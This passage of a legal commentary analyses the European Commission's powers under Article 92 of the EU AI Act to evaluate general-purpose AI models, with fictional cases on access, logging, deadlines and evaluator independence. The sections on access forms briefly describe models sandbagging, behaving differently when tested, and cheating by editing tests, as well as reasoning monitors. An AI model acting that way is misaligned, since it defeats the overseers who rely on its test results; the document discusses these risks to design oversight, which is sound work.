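The Commission must consult the AI Board before every evaluation, including one that follows a qualified alert, because the duty to consult in Article 92(1) applies to both grounds. Article 90 separately requires the Commission to inform the Board before it acts on an alert, but notice alone does not satisfy Article 92(1). The Commission has to ask for the Board's views while it can still change its mind. It could probably inform and consult the Board in the same meeting.

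Article 92 requires the Commission to consult the Board but not to get its agreement, so the Board's opinion is not binding. The article sets no deadline or form for the consultation. Skipping the consultation would still be a serious mistake, because EU courts can annul a decision made without an essential procedural step.

Before requesting access, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue under Article 92(7), in which it asks the provider about its internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risks and its other measures to reduce them. A provider cannot insist on a dialogue or refuse access because none took place. Article 91 allows a similar dialogue before an information request.

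The AI Office has good reasons to invite the provider to a dialogue. The dialogue might settle the matter, and if it does not, the Commission can show that it tried a less intrusive method. However, the dialogue also reveals to the provider what the Commission wants to examine. The invitation restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can fine the provider for the conduct under investigation.

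If the Commission is relying on the compliance ground, a dialogue under Article 92(7) does not replace a formal information request because, on the Act's wording, what a provider says in the dialogue is not information gathered under Article 91.

### Requests from national authorities

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market, can ask the Commission to use its powers only when this is necessary and proportionate to help them with their tasks under the Act, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*. For example, if an Irish authority is investigating a recruitment tool that rejects older applicants, and the cause seems to lie in the underlying model, it can ask the Commission to investigate the model.

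The Commission does not have to agree to an authority's request, and it still needs one of the grounds in Article 92 to evaluate a model. In the Irish example, the Commission would normally begin by asking the model's provider for information. It could evaluate the model if the answer was insufficient, or if the model was one with systemic risk and the problem was serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

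Members of the public may also be able to start this process. Under Article 85, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected infringement of the Act. The Future of Life Institute suggests that such complaints could cover general-purpose models, which might lead an authority to ask the Commission to act. The Institute notes that this reading has not yet been confirmed in practice.

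### An incomplete answer about security

Suppose a fictional Canadian company, Halden, sells a model in the EU. The model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and Halden accepts that the model poses systemic risk, so Article 55 requires Halden to protect it against cyberattacks. In an informal dialogue, the AI Office asks who inside Halden can copy the model's weights. Halden replies that access is "strictly limited".

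The Commission cannot yet use the compliance ground, because it has not requested information under Article 91. It formally requests the list of roles with access to the weights, six months of access records and the reports of any security tests. It gives Halden three weeks to answer. Halden sends the list and a security policy but leaves out the access records and the test reports.

The information is now incomplete, and the Commission could reasonably call it insufficient. But if Halden has just overlooked the reports, demanding access to its systems would be disproportionate. When the Commission asks again, Halden sends a one-page summary stating that its contractors found "no critical issues", and says it deleted the access records. The Commission still cannot tell whether an ordinary employee could copy the weights, and it has little reason to think that a third letter would help.

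The Commission then tells the AI Board which duty it is checking and what it still does not know. Several members would prefer a structured dialogue. The Commission considers their view but decides against a dialogue because Halden has already had two chances to explain.

The Commission now has the grounds for an access decision and has taken the required earlier steps. The decision must still state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and warn of the fines for refusing. Article 94 also gives Halden the procedural rights that businesses have under the EU's market surveillance regulation, adapted to model providers. If the Commission had demanded access straight after the informal dialogue, Halden could have objected that the condition in Article 92(1)(a) had not been met.

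### A qualified alert about cyberattacks

Suppose another invented company, Tarn, makes a model that has systemic risk and is on sale in the EU. Academics publish evidence that a simple trick bypasses the model's safeguards. Without them, the model finds and exploits flaws in hospital software.

Three members of the scientific panel draft an alert, and 34 of the panel's 60 members support it. The alert does not say which version of the model the academics used, so the AI Office asks. The two-week period begins four days later, when the Office receives the answer.

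The AI Office could send Tarn an information request, and Tarn offers to hand over its own test results. But Tarn ran those tests before the academics published the trick, so the results cannot show whether the safeguards withstand it. Tarn also says it has since fixed the problem, which only a new test can confirm. The AI Office decides within the two weeks to evaluate the model on the systemic-risk ground and records why documents would not be enough. It informs the Board of the alert and consults it on the evaluation.

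The Commission can then adopt an access decision, even though it never sent Tarn an information request. It does not need to find first that Tarn infringed the Act.

If only 29 members had supported the alert, the panel could not have issued it, even if only 10 had opposed it, and the AI Office would have had no deadline for a decision. But the academics' evidence would still have been public, and the Commission could have consulted the Board and evaluated the model on its own initiative.

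## What kinds of access can be demanded

Article 92(3) lets the Commission request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation has a longer list: APIs, internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to inspect and modify the state of the system while it is in use. The list begins with "may include", so the Commission can pick from it, combine several items or ask for something else.

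Each access decision must specify the means, tools and components that the provider has to open, and the conditions of access. The reasons, according to the first recital, are legal certainty and proportionality. The European Commission did not define any of the listed forms of access, so their meaning has to come from how companies ordinarily build and run models.

### What an evaluator can learn from each form

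With API access, an evaluator can measure how often the model completes a task or how often a known attack succeeds, without the provider handing over the weights. But providers of commercial APIs often filter inputs and outputs, add hidden instructions, and show only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the answers don't reflect the model alone. If a question about culturing a pathogen is refused, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the question.

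A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, warned that the setup of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, cites this warning and concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

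"Internal access" is the vaguest item. It probably means access to what the provider's own staff can use, such as unreleased versions, the full text of the model's reasoning and the company's testing tools. It would mainly help evaluators by letting them remove the layers around a model one at a time. For example, if a model stops refusing a request when a filter is turned off, the evaluator can tell that the filter caused the refusal.

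Source code shows which checks run on a user's message, in what order, and what happens when one fails. It could also reveal that the provider treats some accounts differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions during it. A provider could similarly change how its system behaves for an account that it knew belonged to the Commission, and tests run from that account would not reveal the difference. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, told the Commission that access to source code adds no value. That claim is too strong, although many evaluations will not need source code.

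Access to the weights allows experiments that an ordinary API does not. The evaluator can read the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text, and look for signs that it treats a test differently from normal use. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further). If a model fails at writing attack code but succeeds after brief training on a few hundred examples, the first result probably understated its ability, because so little training is unlikely to have taught it the whole skill. Some providers offer fine-tuning through an API, in which case the evaluator may not need the weights for this.

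The hosting infrastructure consists of the servers and the software that runs the model on them. Access to it lets an evaluator see which version of the model customers are using, with what settings, and who can log in. This helps an evaluator check compliance with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, which can't be checked by asking the model questions.

The "system state" presumably means everything the running system holds at a given moment: the conversation so far, hidden instructions, the model's reasoning, results from its tools and stored intermediate values. Inspecting the state means reading it, and modifying it means changing part of it and letting the system continue. For example, an evaluator could pause an agent halfway through a task, change a tool's output so that a test database appears to be live, and see whether the agent becomes more careful.

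BSA objected to the word "modify" because it could let the Commission alter a model that customers are using. Evaluators can avoid this risk by working on a separate copy running on the provider's servers. Limiting evaluators to read-only access would rule out the database experiment.

### Why source code and weights are different things

The source code that engineers write to run a language model can be fairly short, because most of it describes which arrays of numbers to multiply and in what order. Those arrays are the weights, which training produces. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes.

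An engineer can work out what a program does by reading its code, but would learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights, which are a very long series of numbers. To find out what the weights do, researchers have to run the model or analyse its activations.

An evaluator who had a model's source code without its weights would learn how the provider built the model but very little about what it can do, because two models with identical code can behave in opposite ways. For example, fine-tuning a cautious model until it stops refusing dangerous requests changes its numerical weights but not its code. To find out what the model can do, the evaluator would have to repeat the training.

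The difference also matters for security. A thief who steals the source code learns the company's methods, which is serious, but one who steals the weights has most of the finished product and needs only the code to run it. Writing that code costs far less than training the model. BSA cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that catalogued 38 ways to attack the security of model weights.

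### Using the weights and taking a copy

Article 2 does not specify whether "access to model weights" means working with the weights on the provider's machines or receiving a copy. An evaluator can do nearly everything they might want to do with the weights, including fine-tuning and reading activations, on the provider's machines if the provider supplies the tools and enough computing power.

Parts of the text can be read as giving the Commission the power to demand a copy of the weights. Article 92(5) requires the provider to "supply the information requested", and weights are information. Under the Implementing Regulation, access can go beyond what employees have, and presumably some employees can copy the weights. The provider must also avoid constraints that seriously hinder the evaluation. If the Commission suspected that a provider was tampering with the test machines, tests run on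 them would be of little use.

The arguments against reading "access" to include delivery are at least as good. The word does not ordinarily mean that. When EU legislators wanted officials to be able to take copies, they said so, as in the Digital Omnibus's rules on inspections concerning AI systems. The Implementing Regulation mentions submitting source code to the Commission, in its rules on a provider's written defence, but never mentions submitting weights.

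The Act's text does not settle whether the Commission can demand a copy of a model. The Commission could perhaps justify doing so in an unusual case, but it would need to explain why supervised use on the provider's machines was not enough. As an alternative to weight access, BSA suggested a secure computing environment in which evaluators run tests while the developer keeps custody of the weights. The Commission could also use such an environment to give evaluators access to the weights.

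### Employee-level access, constraints and speed

Access "may include but is not limited to" every level that the provider grants its employees. The Commission could therefore ask for more access than employees have. For example, it could ask for one evaluator to have permissions that the company normally divides between several teams.

It is less clear whether the Commission could make a provider build something that does not exist. Suppose a provider trained its model from an early stage to refuse dangerous requests and kept no version without that training. Article 2(4) requires access to "all the elements" of the model needed for the evaluation, which seems to mean elements the provider already has. The provider could reasonably resist an order to train a version without the refusal training. It would have a weaker case against an order to switch off a filter or write a small program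 to connect the evaluator's tools.

The main limit is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", a looser standard than "necessary". CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a technology trade association's response, cites a stricter standard in Article 78(2) of the Act, which allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for using their powers. Because the Act ranks above the Implementing Regulation, a provider objecting to a demand, at least one for data, would do better to start from Article 78(2).

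The provider must make sure that the Commission's access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Many providers automatically suspend the accounts of users who repeatedly ask about weapons or computer attacks, and a serious safety evaluation consists largely of such requests. A provider that gave the Commission an ordinary customer account and then suspended it would probably breach this rule.

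The Commission's decision may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before each answer) and throughput (the amount of text the model can process in a given time), because slow access can hinder an evaluation as much as a suspended account. Providers usually measure throughput in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

An evaluation might have 500 tasks, with 10 attempts at each because the model's answers vary and a single attempt is a poor guide to its success rate. If each attempt uses 200,000 tokens, which is plausible for an agent working through a long task, the total is 500 × 10 × 200,000, or one billion tokens. The evaluation would take about 7 days at 100,000 tokens a minute, or about 69 days at 10,000. Testing the model both with and without its safeguards would double those figures to about two weeks or four and a half months, by which time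 the provider might have replaced the model.

Latency causes a different problem, because an agent has to wait for each answer before taking its next step. In a task with 2,000 steps, a delay of 3 seconds per step adds 1 hour and 40 minutes, and a delay of 30 seconds adds nearly 17 hours. Running many tasks at once does not make any one of them finish sooner.

### Switching off the provider's logs

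Providers normally record who uses their models and often what those users ask. Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

A provider that can read the test questions can prepare for them. It could train the model on them or block the particular attacks the evaluators tried, which would improve the model's test results without making it any safer. Uuk supports the power for this reason.

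CCIA Europe objected that logs are part of basic security and that switching them off conflicts with the provider's cybersecurity duty under Article 55. BSA added that a provider without logs cannot verify that the evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. Both objections are strongest when the evaluators have access to the weights, because if someone copied the weights during an evaluation without logs, the provider might never find out who did it.

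The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for a sensible compromise, in which a provider could keep recording that an authorised session had started, how much data left the network and whether anyone copied a protected file, but not the prompts and answers. The provision does not require this division, and read literally it also covers records of the access itself. But the Commission would find it hard to justify switching off an alarm that protects the model weights just to keep its test questions secret. CCIA Europe proposed controlled test environments and BSA proposed a logging protocol agreed by both sides, either of which could work under the final text.

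### Matching access to purpose

What counts as appropriate depends on the question the Commission is trying to answer. Three examples show how different the answers can be.

Suppose the Commission wants to know whether a model can break into industrial control systems. The evaluators need a version without filters or trained refusals, if one exists, because they are measuring the model's full capabilities. They also need to connect it to the tools a human attacker would use. They then repeat the tests with the safeguards in place to see how much risk remains. Fast API access to both versions is usually enough. If the scores are suspiciously low, or fall whenever a task resembles a test, the evaluators have a reason to ask for permission to fine-tune the model or for access to its activations. Access to the hosting infrastructure would add little to this evaluation.

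As a second example, suppose the Commission wants to know whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a provider may use another program to check that text for signs of misconduct. The evaluators could give the model tasks it can pass by cheating, such as by editing a test so that faulty software passes. They would record how often the model cheats and how often the monitoring program flags it. They would need the full reasoning, because a summary might leave out the evidence of cheating.

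The evaluators also need to know whether the model's written reasoning affects what it does. They can stop the model partway, delete or reverse a step in the reasoning, and let it continue. If the answer hardly ever changes, the reasoning may be a poor guide to how the model reached it. This test requires internal access and permission to modify the system state, but a copy of the weights would be more than it needs.

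The third purpose is to confirm that customers are using the model that evaluators tested. Through an API, evaluators can send both models the same prompts and compare the answers statistically, but a small difference is easy to miss. Access to the infrastructure allows a better check using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. Evaluators compare the hash of the weights they tested with the hash of the weights loaded on a random sample of the provider's production servers.

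Matching hashes do not prove that the whole service is the same, because the provider may have changed the hidden instructions or filters. The evaluators would also have to look at the configuration and perhaps the source code. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, since providers often compress weights to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the hash. The provider would then have to show how it made the compressed version, and the evaluators could repeat the compression or rerun some of the tests.

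### Whether the Implementing Regulation goes beyond the Act

BSA argued that the draft's list of access powers went "considerably further" than the Act. CCIA Europe said the list contrasted strongly with Article 92(3). It also argued explicitly that an implementing act cannot extend the Commission's powers, but it made that argument about a different provision, on interim measures.

Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can adopt implementing acts where an EU law must be implemented under uniform conditions. Supplementing a law requires a delegated act under Article 290. The Court of Justice explained the difference in *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13), a 2014 judgment that upheld a Commission measure on the EU's network of employment services. An implementing act must comply with the essential general aims of the law and be necessary or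 appropriate for implementing it. It may not supplement or amend the law, even on non-essential points.

A provider would argue that the reference to weights supplements the Act. Article 53 uses the word "weights" to define the open-source exemption. Annex VII gives the bodies that certify some high-risk systems access to trained models and their parameters, but only after other reasonable means of checking have failed. Article 92 contains neither the word "weights" nor that safeguard, which suggests that the legislators did not intend to include weights.

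The provider could also cite the Court's 2012 judgment on maritime border surveillance, *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10). The Court annulled detailed rules that gave border guards powers to stop ships and detain people, because the legislature itself had to make such important choices. Compelled access to a company's most valuable trade secret is also an intrusion, though a much less serious one than detention.

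The Commission would answer that "including source code" is only an example of technical means. Article 92(3) grants access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the weights are most of what a model is. A power to access the model would be strange if it covered the surrounding code but not the weights. Article 92(6) also requires the Commission to set out "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations", so the legislators expected it to add detail.

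The Court has accepted fairly substantial detail in an implementing regulation before. In *Fenix International* (C-695/20, 2023), the operator of OnlyFans challenged a regulation that presumed online platforms to be the sellers of their users' services for VAT purposes. The Court held that the regulation only clarified the underlying directive.

The Commission has the better argument on weights, but its position on infrastructure is weaker and depends on who controls the servers. If the provider runs its own servers, the Commission can cite the Article 55 duty to protect the model's physical infrastructure. But BSA notes that many models run on other companies' cloud platforms, sometimes on several at once, and the provider may have no legal right to let anyone inspect them. An open-weight model may run on thousands of machines whose owners are unknown to the developer. Article 92 places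 duties on the model's provider and gives the Commission no power over a cloud company that only hosts the model. A provider could be expected to grant only the access its hosting contract allows.

Uuk welcomed the list partly because it would limit the risk of long legal battles over the Commission's powers. The list helps, but even if a provider persuaded a court to strike weights from Article 2, the Commission could base its next demand directly on the open wording of Article 92(3). To withhold its weights, the provider would have to persuade the court that the Act itself excludes them.

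CCIA Europe also argued that API access should be the preferred method, with anything "further" as a last resort. Starting with an API will often be the proportionate choice, but Article 92(3) does not require it. The article has no equivalent of the condition in Article 74(13), which lets national authorities see a high-risk AI system's source code only if testing and documentation have proved insufficient.

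### The draft and the consultation

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the draft, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarises it. Both show how the wording on access changed before adoption.

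| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link to the purpose | No express test in the list of access powers | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Employee-level access | "all levels of access granted to employees" | The same levels, with express permission to go beyond them |
| System state | Inspect and modify "system state interaction with the model" | Inspect and modify the system state "during interaction with the model" |
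| Logging | The provider may have to "disable and remove" it | The provider may have to disable it |
| Timing | In a "timely and effective manner" | Without undue delay and within the time limit in the decision |
| Real-time data through APIs | The Commission defines the methods and duration | The same, but it may first invite the provider to propose other methods |

The trade associations won some changes in wording but failed to shorten the list. BSA had asked the Commission to delete source code, weights, employee-level access, the logging rule and the power to modify the system state, but the Commission kept all five. Removing source code from the list would have made little difference, because the Act itself names it.

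The associations' most useful gain is the new link between access and the purpose of the evaluation. BSA had complained that no necessity test connected the two. AI & Partners, a business association in the Netherlands, had called employee-level access "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", since every company organises its permissions differently. According to PPC Land, it proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. The Commission adopted the reference to objectives, but chose the looser word "appropriate" and kept employee-level access.

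AI & Partners also wanted a way for providers to contest the terms of access before complying. The final text has no special procedure for this. BSA asked for a compulsory structured dialogue before each access decision, but the dialogue remains optional. BSA also asked the Commission to limit infrastructure access to servers that the provider owns or controls, and to deal directly with hosting companies where necessary. The Commission did neither, so it will have to address third-party hosting in individual decisions.

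BSA also objected more broadly to weight access because regulators expect companies to guard their weights closely and would now be ordering them to let outsiders in. It warned that governments with weaker legal protections could cite the EU's example when making their own demands. Both concerns are reasonable but apply mainly to handing over copies of the weights. Supervised work on the provider's machines creates much less risk of theft and would be a less useful precedent for a government that wanted the weights for itself.

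Uuk wanted the Commission to keep the broad list and go further, mainly by explicitly providing for access to two versions of a model, one before the provider applies safety mitigations and one with its guardrails in place. The final text mentions neither. The Commission can probably still ask for a version without mitigations where one exists, because the provider must give access to all the necessary elements of the model, but an express rule would have made a refusal harder to defend.

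Uuk also asked for evaluation periods to match a model's complexity and risk, and to be longer for models with systemic risk. The final text sets no minimum or maximum period. The rules on throughput and on constraints that impede an evaluation may partly make up for this, since evaluators with fast access can do more in the same time. CCIA Europe, BSA and Uuk did not discuss either rule in their comments on the draft, so the Commission probably added both afterwards.

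### On-site inspections

Under Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, Commission officials can enter the premises of a very large online platform or search engine, examine and copy records, seal rooms and question staff. They can also require explanations of the company's algorithms and IT systems. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

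Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the provider itself has to give the Commission access to the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it, but Article 92 does not let the Commission send officials into the provider's offices to connect their own equipment.

The Digital Omnibus created inspection powers much like those in the Digital Services Act, but only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Under the text in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), officials can carry out remote and on-site inspections, seal premises and record staff's answers. They must ask a judge for permission where national law requires it. These powers have applied since August 2026, but detailed procedural rules for enforcement against AI systems were still in draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft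 Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) appeared.

If a company makes both a chatbot and the model behind it, an inspection of the chatbot might turn up evidence about the model. The Omnibus restricts the use of information from inspections to the purposes of the AI Act, which also sets out the duties of model providers, so the Commission could argue that it may use that evidence in a case about the model. But the inspection itself must serve the supervision of AI systems, and a company could challenge one whose real aim was to obtain the model's weights.

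A search of a provider's premises might not find much, because officials can enter only premises in the EU. An American provider might keep contracts and laptops in its Dublin office but store the model's weights on servers in Texas. An access decision under Article 92 is addressed to the provider, wherever it keeps the model, so it can require the provider to give access to those servers.

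## Conditions on an access decision and on those who carry out the evaluation

Under Article 92(4) of the AI Act, an access decision by the European Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, set a period for the provider to give access, and mention the fines for failing to do so. Under Article 2(1) of the Implementing Regulation, the decision must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access.

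Halden, the fictional Canadian company that twice failed to show who could copy its model's weights, might receive a decision with these contents:

| What the Commission must state | Source of the rule | Halden's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Article 92(4) | The compliance ground in Article 92(1)(a) |
| Purpose | Article 92(4) | To check whether Halden protects its weights as Article 55 requires |
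| Reasons | Article 92(4) | After two information requests, Halden has supplied no test reports and says it deleted its access records |
| Means and tools | Article 2(1) | Read-only accounts on the system that manages staff permissions |
| Components | Article 2(1) | The security settings of the servers that store the weights |
| Conditions | Article 2(1) | Two evaluators, with a Halden engineer present |
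| Deadline | Both articles | 14 days |
| Fines | Article 92(4) | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Remedies | Article 94 | An action in the EU courts within two months |

The purpose is the question the Commission wants to answer, and the reasons explain why it needs access to do so. A provider that wants to resist access will examine the reasons first.

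The Commission does not request the weights in this decision, because it does not need them to find out who can copy them. If it had requested them, Halden could have objected that the access was not appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation.

### Request or decision

The Act calls the Commission's demand a "request for access", while the Implementing Regulation refers to "a decision requesting access". In competition cases and under the Digital Services Act, this difference determines whether the Commission can fine a company for not answering a request for information. The company must answer if the Commission requests the information by formal decision. It can ignore a "simple request" without being liable to a fine, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer.

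The AI Act does not make this distinction. The AI Office nevertheless titled its first information requests, sent on 24 August 2026, "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so a provider that left one of these requests unanswered because of what the title means in competition law would risk a fine.

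Requiring a "decision" for access to a model has three practical consequences. Someone with authority to adopt decisions for the Commission has to approve the demand, so an email from an AI Office official is not enough. The provider can challenge the decision in court. The Commission will also find it harder to deny the provider the procedural rights that EU law attaches to decisions.

The Commission can still ask for access informally, and a provider can agree. If the provider declines, the Commission would be unwise to fine it based on the informal request alone. Article 101 penalises a failure to give access and does not mention a decision, but the provider could argue that nobody had set the deadline or specified the access as Article 2(1) requires.

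### Whether the Commission must hear the provider first

Article 94 gives model providers an adapted form of the rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a decision, send it to the company without delay, and explain the company's remedies and the deadlines for using them. Before deciding, the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent.

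It is debatable whether the right to comment applies to access decisions. Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order", and the Commission called the demand for access a decision. The Act gives providers a more specific right to be heard, but only before a fine. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives everyone a right to be heard before an individual measure that would adversely affect them is taken.

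The Commission could argue, however, that a provider does not need a hearing until it faces a fine. The legislators wrote Article 18 mainly for authorities that take products off the market, whereas an access decision is only a step in an investigation. In competition cases, the Commission orders companies to produce documents without a formal hearing, and the companies defend themselves later if it brings charges. Recital 164, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya prints beside Article 94, says that providers should have the Article 18 rights "where needed", in addition to those in the Act.

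I think the wording favours a hearing.

Article 94 makes no exception for investigative steps, and a recital cannot add one. A hearing would also be useful, because the provider knows better than the Commission whether its servers can deliver the required speed or whether a requested version of the model exists. It would delay the Commission by about two weeks, which is a much smaller setback than having a court annul the decision.

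A hearing gives the provider some warning, which matters if the Commission suspects the provider of tampering with evidence. Article 18 allows an authority to skip the hearing when the decision is urgent, but not to preserve secrecy. However, the Commission only has to disclose the access it wants and its grounds, so it can keep the test questions secret.

The AI Office could probably use a structured dialogue as the hearing if it described the planned access and gave the provider 10 working days to comment. A general conversation about the provider's internal testing would not be enough.

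In an emergency, the Commission can order access before hearing the provider. If criminals were already using a model from the fictional company Tarn to attack hospitals, waiting two weeks would be hard to justify. The Commission would have to hear Tarn as soon as possible after ordering access and promptly review its decision.

### How the Commission sets and extends deadlines

There is no minimum or maximum period for giving access. Article 13 of the Implementing Regulation requires the European Commission to consider all relevant facts, law and interests, including the provider's ability to exercise its right to be heard and the need for an efficient investigation. An API account might take a day to set up, while a secure environment for experiments on the weights could take weeks.

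As with an information request, a provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons, but it has no right to an extension. A request that says only that the provider's engineers are busy is unlikely to succeed. It has a better chance if it includes a plan showing which parts of the access are ready and when the rest will follow.

The provider must also give access "without undue delay", so it should not wait until the last day if it could give access sooner.

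If the Commission sends Halden the planned terms of access on Monday 11 January 2027, the 10 working days for comments start on Tuesday and end on Monday 25 January. If Halden then receives the decision on Friday 29 January, with a 14-day deadline, the period starts under Article 12 on the next working day, Monday 1 February, and the fourteenth day is Sunday 14 February. The EU's general rules on time limits move a deadline that falls on a weekend to the next working day, so Halden has until Monday 15 February, five weeks after it first saw the terms.

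If Halden also has to send documents, it should send them before that afternoon, because they count as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, not the day Halden sends them. A file does not count as received if it does not open, contains malware or has a signature the Commission cannot verify, but the Commission must give Halden a chance to fix the problem.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to decide in advance who will handle requests for access, who will carry out the legal review and when to involve senior management. With a two-week deadline, a company loses valuable time if it first has to work out which department is responsible.

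### How the Commission chooses outside experts

If the Commission uses independent experts instead of AI Office staff, Article 4 of the Implementing Regulation provides three ways to find them:

- The Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria. It may use the call to create a standing list and later choose experts from that list without another selection procedure.
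- It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel.
- It can hire experts through the EU's ordinary public procurement procedures.

The European Commission's (2025) call was for members of the scientific panel, not for a standing list of evaluators, but the Commission can appoint any panel member directly as an evaluator. At least four-fifths of the panel must be nationals of EU or European Economic Area countries. The Implementing Regulation sets no such quota for experts the Commission finds through a call or tender, which helps if the best specialist in a particular kind of cyberattack comes from elsewhere, such as the United States.

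An "expert" can apparently be an organisation as well as a person, since the Commission has to look at an expert's ownership, management and personnel. This matters because a large evaluation needs engineers, computing power and testing software as well as scientific judgement.

All experts must meet the criteria for panel members in Article 68(2) of the Act, including independence from "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models. To assess this, the Commission must take into account:

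- whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a provider
- whether the expert has had contracts with the provider concerned, or any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation
- whether the Commission has appointed the expert to conduct evaluations before

The last factor is odd in a test of independence from AI companies. The Commission may want to avoid relying on the same evaluator every time, but the Implementing Regulation contains no explanation.

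Experts must declare any interest that could compromise their independence or that people could reasonably see as compromising it, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They must remain independent throughout the appointment. The Commission must also assess their information security before appointing them, and they must commit to maintaining suitable protocols.

### Objecting to an expert

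A provider can send the Commission reasoned observations if it believes that an expert does not meet the criteria. The provider cannot veto the expert, and the evaluation continues while the Commission considers the objection. The Implementing Regulation does not expressly require the Commission to tell the provider who the experts are, but the provider could not use its right to object without knowing this.

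The Commission may end an appointment on the basis of such an objection only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria, and even then it does not have to. A lower standard applies when circumstances change during the appointment. The Commission can then remove an expert if the change casts "serious doubt" on the expert's independence. It can also remove an expert who fails to protect confidential information adequately.

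The timing of an expert's tie to a company can therefore matter more than its importance. If an expert signs a consulting contract with a rival company halfway through an evaluation, serious doubt about the expert's independence is enough. If the expert had the same contract from the start and the Commission accepted it, the provider has to prove beyond any real argument that the expert is not independent.

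Proof may be hard for a provider to obtain. It can check the declarations of interest of panel members, because the Commission must publish them. The Implementing Regulation requires other experts to make a declaration but does not require the Commission to publish it, and a provider will seldom know what its competitors have paid an outside laboratory.

The rule on objections also contains a drafting error. It refers to observations submitted under Article 3(4), which covers confidentiality, but the right to submit them is in Article 3(5). A court would almost certainly read the reference as Article 3(5).

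The European Commission might appoint one of the three panel members who drafted the alert about Tarn's model to evaluate that model. The panel's rules would require the Commission to consider whether the appointment would affect the member's current work for the panel, and to reassign that work if so. They do not require it to consider whether having written the alert would affect the evaluation. Tarn could still object that the member cannot be objective, because objectivity is one of the Article 68(2) criteria, but it would face the same high standard of proof.

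### An evaluator with AI companies as clients

Pellworth is an invented testing firm that specialises in cyberattacks. Over the past year, three-quarters of its income came from testing models for three AI companies before release. Tarn was not one of them, but Pellworth worked for Tarn until 14 months ago. The Commission wants Pellworth to evaluate Tarn's model.

On a strict reading of the Act, Pellworth is ineligible. Article 68(2) requires independence from any provider, and a firm that earns most of its revenue from three providers is not obviously independent. The Implementing Regulation cannot relax this requirement.

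The Commission would answer that the Act does not define independence. Under the Implementing Regulation, contracts are a factor to consider, but they do not automatically rule out an appointment, and the panel's rules appear to exclude only contracts that could affect a member's independence. On this reading, the Commission could appoint Pellworth after examining how much Pellworth depends on each client and whether any contract is still running.

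The old contract with Tarn falls outside the 12 months, but the words "at least" allow the Commission to look further back. It should do so here, because if Pellworth tested an earlier version of the same model and declared that version's safeguards sound, it would now be checking its own work.

Pellworth's current clients create two opposite risks. Pellworth might go easy on Tarn to reassure other companies that it is a safe firm to hire, or it might be harsh because its clients compete with Tarn. Tarn could easily prove that the contracts exist, but it would struggle to show that they manifestly and unequivocally destroy Pellworth's independence when the Commission had already considered them and decided otherwise.

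The case for appointing firms like Pellworth is that people largely learn to test advanced models by doing it, often with access that AI companies provide. If any contract in the past year disqualified an evaluator, the Commission would lose many of the people who know how these models fail. Those who remained might run a weak evaluation that missed a dangerous capability, which would be worse than a conflict of interest that everybody knew about.

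The shortage of independent evaluators is easy to overstate. The European Commission filled all 60 places on the scientific panel with people it considers independent, most of them academics, and their expertise includes capability evaluation and cyber offence. But they are individuals with other work rather than ready-made testing teams, so the panel is better evidence of independent scientists than of independent laboratories.

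A sensible compromise would be to exclude firms that have tested the same model or currently work for its provider, and to judge other ties by their size. The Commission could also have a panel member without industry ties design the tests and check the results, while a firm like Pellworth runs the tests. The Implementing Regulation allows both arrangements but does not require either.

### Protecting trade secrets

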